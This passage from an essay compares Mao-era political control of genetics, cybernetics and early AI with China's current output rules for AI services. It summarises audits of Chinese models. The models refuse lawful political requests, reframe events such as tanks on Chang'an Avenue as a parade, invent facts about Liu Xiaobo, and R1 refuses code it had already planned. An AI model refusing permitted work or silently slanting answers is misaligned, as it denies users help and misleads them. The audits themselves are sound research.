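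| Genetics, 1952–56 | Banned | Had to recant or lose their work |
| Genetics, 1957–66 | Legal, with local attacks | Some faced mass meetings |
| Genetics, 1966–76 | Condemned | Denounced, Tan among them |
| Resonance theory | Taught only as an error | Some teachers attacked |
| Quantum mechanics | Interpretation condemned, equations kept | Some teachers attacked |
| Psychology | Condemned as pseudoscience | Denounced; institute closed |
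| Relativity | Condemned from 1968 | Defenders overruled |
| Straton model | Encouraged | Some criticized after 1966 |
| Nuclear weapons | Left alone | Partly protected |

### Cybernetics and early artificial intelligence

The closest comparison to AI is cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines that the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Wiener held that living things and machines both reach their goals through feedback, as a thermostat does when it measures a room's temperature and adjusts the heating. This implied that one theory could describe both brains and machines.

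In the early 1950s cybernetics was among the "bourgeois" theories that Chinese scientists had to renounce. Zhang (2024) recounts in *Integrating Humans with Machines* how its standing changed with a new translation of its name. A Soviet dictionary published in Chinese in 1955 had condemned cybernetics under a name meaning "brain mechanism theory". When two editors wanted to print a favourable Soviet article, they consulted Gong Yuzhi of the Propaganda Department's science division. They chose *kongzhi lun*, "theory of control", which does not mention the brain and sounds like engineering.

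Cybernetics did well as engineering. Its best-known advocate was Qian Xuesen, who returned from America in 1955 to found China's missile industry. In its 1956 research plan, the Party singled out computing and automation for emergency support. When Soviet experts left in 1960, the Academy cancelled 21 research projects but kept every one on computing and semiconductors.

The idea that machines might think had no such protection. In December 1963 Mao wrote comments on a report about Soviet debates over cybernetics. He approved of those who said that machines differ from people because only people are creative. He called those who wanted more research on the symbiosis of humans and machines "reconciliationists", and he dismissed the use of cybernetics to solve social problems as subjective idealism. Wu Yunzeng, a computer scientist at Peking University, explained the distinction between machines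 and people in the *People's Daily* in 1965. He wrote that human thought developed through labour as well as through the nervous system, so an electronic system is different in kind. In 1966 a popular science magazine apologized for serializing a Soviet story about a robot that becomes conscious.

Jiang Xinsong's career shows both kinds of control. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Robotics Dream Began in 1972*, Jiang, who designed memory units for some of China's first computers, was labelled a rightist in 1957. He was accused, among other things, of saying that much of what the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* printed was untrue. The authorities sent him to do hard labour in the countryside, then called him back in December 1958 because they needed automation engineers. He kept the label until 1963. In 1967 he went through brutal denunciation sessions, and again he was rescued because his skills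 were needed, this time by a steel mill in Anshan to maintain a rolling machine that was the only one of its type in China.

In 1972 Jiang and two colleagues wrote a petition, *On Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, asking Beijing to invest in the field. The Academy's leaders were sympathetic but politically constrained, and many people in industry thought robots belonged in science fiction. After a new campaign began, radicals denounced AI as "idealist pseudoscience". One magazine argued that if artificial things could create intelligence, something cleverer than humans was bound to appear, and evidently took this as proof that the idea was absurd. It also described the Soviet scientists who promoted AI as traitors.

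The Party punished Jiang in 1957 for his politics, and no one objected to his computers at the time. By the mid-1970s, radicals were attacking the idea of AI itself. It is hard to say how much research these attacks prevented. The field in China was tiny, and industry had turned Jiang down in 1973 for reasons that had little to do with ideology. The political obstacle also disappeared quickly. The national science plan of 1978 said that computers could take over some functions of mental labour, and in 1979 Jiang attended an international AI conference in Tokyo.

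### Why the attacks came back

Gordin and colleagues use the term "ideologically correct science" for attempts by a state, or forces within it, to change the content and institutions of science to fit an ideology. They compare six countries, from revolutionary France to Cold War America, and describe a pattern with four steps:

1. The state purges unacceptable scientists and institutions.
2. It recruits acceptable scientists.
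3. It trains new ones and creates new institutions.
4. The new science appears.

Chinese genetics went through the first three steps between 1949 and 1952, with C. C. Li's removal, the rise of Le Tianyu's group and the new Michurinist courses. The fourth was unnecessary because the doctrine came ready-made from Moscow. During the Cultural Revolution radicals purged scientists again, and from 1971 universities admitted workers, peasants and soldiers on political criteria. But this produced no new science. The Shanghai volume of 1970 condemned both schools of genetics without proposing an alternative.

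Gordin and colleagues find that the Party under Mao usually purged scientists for their political opinions or their background, such as training in the West, and that Lysenkoism was one of a few cases in which it persecuted people for their scientific beliefs. Jiang and Qian Weichang fit the usual pattern well, but Hu Huakai's evidence suggests there were more exceptions. Resonance theory and psychology were also attacked for their content, and Yu Xianjue's accusers went through his thesis as well as his past.

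The historian Laurence Schneider argues that the cause went deeper than imitation of the Soviet Union. In a 2005 review of Schneider's *Biology and Revolution in Twentieth-Century China*, Wang quotes him as saying that without Soviet Lysenkoism, the Party "would have invented something like it on its own". Schneider thinks the real threat to Mao was a scientific community with its own authority and foreign connections. Wang, one of the four scholars who described the four-step pattern, finds the argument against mere imitation convincing.

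A good deal of evidence supports Schneider. The attacks continued after China broke with the Soviet Union, and Chinese critics were attacking Soviet opinion on thinking machines. In the early 1940s, before Lysenko's doctrine reached China, the Party had already punished scientists at its base in Yan'an for insisting on basic research. In 1958 the most eminent professors tended to attract the most wall posters. But the 1957 directive told officials to protect the scientists with the greatest achievements, and the bomb programme relied on physicists with plenty of authority. "Something like it" is also vague. The Party could clearly invent persecutions of scientists by itself, but the one doctrine it made compulsory in place of a working science was imported from the Soviet Union.

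Hu Huakai attributes the renewed attacks to the Party's lasting belief that bourgeois ideas contaminate science and must be removed. The reprieves of 1956 and 1961 only restricted how this could be done. In October 1956, two months after telling the Qingdao symposium to stop calling Morgan's school idealist, Yu Guangyuan oversaw a twelve-year plan for the philosophy of science. One of its tasks was to criticize idealist distortions in mathematics and the natural sciences, and a new journal, *Studies in Dialectics of Nature*, was to publish the results. The journal later carried attacks on human genetics and on thinking machines. In 1958 Gong Yuzhi, who had helped find a harmless name for cybernetics, argued that if Morganists were free to contend, Marxists were free to criticize them. Hu's explanation accounts well for why the attacks could resume so easily, but the political campaigns explain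 their timing.

These accounts lead to different expectations about a recurrence. If Gordin and colleagues are right, a new crackdown would target scientists for their opinions and connections and mostly leave their theories alone, especially in fields with military uses. The Party treated the astrophysicist Fang Lizhi this way in the 1980s. It expelled him and removed him from his university post over student unrest, but let him continue his research at an observatory, away from students, and even publicized that research. If Schneider is right, a crackdown could come whenever scientists gain an authority that the Party does not control, and almost any doctrine could serve as the pretext.

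On Hu Huakai's account, the attacks could recur only if the Party again claimed that philosophy can settle scientific questions. A report prepared under Deng in 1975 rejected that claim, and radicals attacked the report. In March 1978, Deng told a national science conference that science is a productive force, which in Marxist terms means that it has no class character. If the Party revived the claim, that would be easier to detect than the conditions in the other two accounts, because the Party would have to tell its officials before they could act on it.

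## Political control and research in Chinese AI today

The Chinese government publishes many of its demands on AI companies. Most are output rules, legal and technical requirements on what a public AI service may produce. They apply mainly to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to write by training on huge collections of text.

### The output rules

China's basic regulation on generative AI services is the Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it launches. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's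 *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026).

"Core socialist values" is too vague to test a chatbot against, so a national standard breaks the phrase down into specific risks. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), in force since 1 November 2025, lists 31 risks. Eight count as violations of core socialist values, ranging from subversion and separatism to pornography. The rest cover matters such as discrimination, trade secrets and privacy. The companies apparently write the test questions themselves.

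| What the test checks | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Model refuses what it should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Model answers what it should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

The questions in the last row must cover China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, and a model may refuse only 15 out of 300. A company therefore has to get its model to discuss Chinese history in an acceptable way, because a model that refused everything political would fail.

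The 90% mark also applies to the model's own output, before any further processing. Putting a keyword filter in front of an unrestricted model is not enough, so companies have a reason to build the restrictions in during training. The standard also bars companies from using a source of training text if more than 5% of it is "illegal and unhealthy" information.

### What the audits found

A company can control how its model behaves by filtering questions and answers on its own service, or by training the behaviour into the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. Many Chinese companies publish their weights. Anyone who downloads them avoids the filter, but the trained behaviour remains.

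*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's own service in February and March 2025 with questions in Mandarin about 646 sensitive topics. For some topics, the filter let through no answer, and the service returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". *R1dacted* (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 model also censored its answers when run on a local machine, without that filter. The same researchers put their 10,030 prompts to Alibaba's QwQ-32B and got 13 clear refusals. Both companies worked under the same regulation, but the weights they released behaved very differently.

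The regulation seems to have had an effect. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the others refused less than 3% of the time. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one of the four whose tested version came out before the 2023 measures took effect. This is only one model, and Pan and Xu do not claim causation. They also found that some answers were invented. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

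Counting only refusals misses answers that promote the Chinese government's account. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted the two separately in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. They tested nine downloadable models that can describe pictures, seven of them Chinese, in 21,708 trials, half in Chinese and half in English. One answer that promoted the government's account described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a "military parade". The Chinese models gave such answers in 18.7% of Chinese-language trials and 7.1% of English-language ones, compared with 6.4% and 1.6% for the two other models.

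Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6% while government framing rose from 4.8% to 33.0%. One would expect this from a company trying to pass both halves of the exam, but the standard had not been in force for long when the newest model came out, and the four models differ in size and design. The percentages are also rough, and the real rates are probably higher, because the AI model used as a judge missed more than half of the cases that human experts identified. With so few models, the gap between the Chinese and non-Chinese groups was not statistically significant.

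*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models with 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place names and the word for the government between versions. In English, four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of the same requests set in a foreign democracy and 29% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, made by the Beijing company Moonshot, offered a framework for organizing a petition in a Canadian city but declined to help with the same petition in China. Four American models also refused more often when the setting was China, rejecting 23% of those requests and none of the ones set abroad.

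The Chinese models often refused requests to organize people, even on the government's behalf. They refused 54% of requests to mobilize people in support of the government, compared with 24% of requests merely to express support. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the gap between China and abroad shrank considerably, partly because the models gave evasive answers more often than refusals. The experiment can't show whether the models' behavior comes from filters or from their weights. It also provides little evidence about how restrictive Chinese models are in general, since their overall tendency to refuse political requests did not differ reliably from that of the American models.

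### Side effects on other abilities

Political training might damage a model's abilities in areas that have nothing to do with politics. This would be more serious for research than making the model unhelpful about Tiananmen, which would matter little on its own.

Political control does damage Chinese models' answers on subjects close to politically sensitive ones. CEIAS, a think tank in Bratislava, asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 37 countries and entities in April 2026. Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi began with Australia and moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On the ten most affected topics, material about China displaced much or all of the answer 24% of the time in English and 59% in Mandarin. Questions about food and geography didn't have this problem, except when they concerned Taiwan. CEIAS ran each question only once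 per language and used an AI model to score the answers. It also sent the queries through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to various hosts, so some of the behaviour may come from the hosts. Even so, these answers would be a problem for anyone using the models to study foreign politics.

Computer code is a better test, because a program has no obvious political content. CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the raw weights of DeepSeek-R1 to avoid any filter. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 coding tasks, each combined with 121 variants of a background sentence about who wanted the code. The model answered every combination five times. With no background sentence, 19% of the code had serious vulnerabilities, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

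CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek meant its model to produce insecure code. It suggests that political training may have taught the model to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that this association led it to write less secure code. Researchers have seen similar effects in other models, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour led to bad behaviour in other areas.

The gap between 27.2% and 19% is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Each variant produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 flawed programs, and 19% would be about 48. Two samples of that size would differ by this much by chance roughly one time in thirty, and CrowdStrike tried 121 variants, so a few gaps this large should turn up even if the background sentence made no difference. However, CrowdStrike also reports significant effects for several related triggers, including Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a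 spiritual movement banned in China, and chance is less likely to explain that pattern. An independent check would be valuable, since CrowdStrike sells security products.

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz on the forum LessWrong, reports that gersonkroiz and a collaborator tried several ways to reproduce the result and found no effect. This is weak evidence against CrowdStrike, because the pair's grader rated about 85% of the code as vulnerable before they added any trigger, which left little room for an increase. They also had no background in security, and CrowdStrike had left out details they needed. But a commenter who read the programs thought most of them were insecure, which is hard to reconcile with CrowdStrike's baseline of 19%.

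CrowdStrike's other finding is easier to believe. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. R1's visible reasoning sometimes contained a complete plan for the program, followed by a one-line refusal, so it still had the ability to write the code. Liu and colleagues found something similar when they asked Chinese models to classify political requests instead of carrying them out. Three of the four correctly recognized about 95% of requests for criticism that involved no organizing, although the Chinese models had refused 42% of such requests.

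Removing the restrictions provides further evidence. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes groups that retrained R1, or edited its weights, to make it answer political questions factually. The altered models kept their reasoning ability and largely kept their scores on standard tests. If the political training had greatly reduced R1's general ability, removing its effects should have produced a noticeable gain. This only tests restrictions added late in training. If a filter had removed certain books from the training data, these methods would not recover their contents.

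Political restrictions can even make a model look safer. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measured whether 19 models would help with propaganda campaigns, and Chinese models complied less than most Western ones. After testing models with 50 factual claims critical of China, the researchers concluded that censorship accounted for part of the low compliance of two Chinese companies' models.

### Whether Chinese models have fallen behind

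Chinese models caught up after the 2023 measures took effect, which suggests that ideology is not crippling Chinese AI. Singer and Sheehan (2025) write in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, put Chinese models at the global frontier. CrowdStrike found that in many cases R1's code was as good as that of other leading models of the time.

Even if Chinese models lag, the output rules may not be the cause, because the United States also limits China's supply of chips. It restricted exports of advanced processors in October 2022. Singer and Sheehan judge that the effect was modest, since Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the limits. But stockpiles run down, and training large models takes many chips.

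A shortage of chips could therefore produce a gap even if ideology had no effect. Ideology could also be holding Chinese companies back while good engineering makes up for it. Measuring this effect would require comparing models trained on the same hardware by equally skilled teams, with and without the rules.

### The Party and scientific questions

The 1952 ban dictated which theory of heredity biologists taught, but the AI output rules do not prescribe a theory of learning for companies to accept. The national standard covers only services offered to the public, so it does not apply to a model that stays in the laboratory. It also calls for companies to bring their models' answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". The words "mainstream perception" leave officials plenty of room, but "common scientific knowledge" makes accepted science the measure of a correct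 answer, whereas the 1952 ban excluded Mendelian genetics despite its scientific support.

The state influences which methods researchers pursue, mainly through funding. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) identifies three lines of work named in the government's 2017 AI plan: conventional machine learning, building AI by copying the structure of the brain, and connecting brains directly to computers. Hannas and colleagues found that large-scale machine learning got most of the resources and attention in China, as it did elsewhere, although a government that disliked language models for political reasons could have replaced them with the other two approaches. In 2021 Baidu and Pengcheng Laboratory launched a language model with 260 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and Alibaba announced one with 10 trillion. Funding several approaches at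 once is a normal precaution in case some fail, and it leaves researchers free to show that one of them doesn't work.

Chinese scholars have also persuaded the regulator to change its rules. The Cyberspace Administration's first draft of the generative AI rules, in April 2023, required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and outputs, which Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible. Scholars proposed changes at roundtables and in articles, while Baidu and other companies lobbied privately. The final version in July adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. Several universities, along with DeepSeek and Alibaba, later helped draft the national standard. These disputes were about how to regulate a product, so they don't show how the Party would treat a researcher who challenged it on something more sensitive. It could restrict that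 person's travel or publications without taking a position on a theory.

The official attitude to thinking machines has changed since radicals denounced AI as pseudoscience in the mid-1970s. The 2017 plan aims to make China the world's leading AI power by 2030. Also in 2017, a national engineering laboratory led by Baidu said it would build a research platform for general AI, which Hannas and colleagues describe as software that can work more autonomously in new situations. Beijing also has an institute with general AI in its name. This is good evidence that general AI is now a respectable goal, but not that researchers can debate it openly, since a government can fund work without allowing that.

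### Pragmatists and pessimists

One view is that the Party is pragmatic and loosens its control of AI when it needs results. Singer and Sheehan divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into periods of loosening and tightening. The government left the industry mostly alone until 2020, then cracked down on technology companies once it felt confident that China was catching up. ChatGPT's arrival in November 2022 showed that China had fallen behind, at a time when the economy was weak and youth unemployment was heading above 20%. Within months the regulator was softening its rules. On this view, the Party cares about ideology but will not let it seriously hold back a technology it badly wants, just as it kept its physicists working on the bomb. The exam's limit on unnecessary refusals fits this view well, because it forces companies to keep their products useful.

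People who expect ideology to hold China back can cite the same history. If the Party relaxes control when it feels weak, success could endanger research by making the Party feel strong enough to tighten control. The rules from the last crackdown required recommendation algorithms to "actively transmit positive energy", which nobody could enforce consistently. The newer rules apply to the training data and the model itself, where mistakes are harder to find and undo. As researchers hand more work to AI, a model that avoids certain subjects, or gives the official account without saying so, could distort research that no official ever took an interest in. The CEIAS results make this plausible for politics and history. The best evidence so far for mathematics or engineering is CrowdStrike's, and it is weak.

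Singer and Sheehan argue from economic and technology policy, while Pan and Xu, and Liu and colleagues, draw on research into how China censors social media. Neither argument depends on Lysenko, and the crackdown of 2020 to 2022 is the more relevant precedent for both sides. The government blocked the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and wrote rules for the algorithms used to select what people read. The government was confident, ideological and willing to destroy a great deal of commercial value, and its targets were companies and the flow of information.
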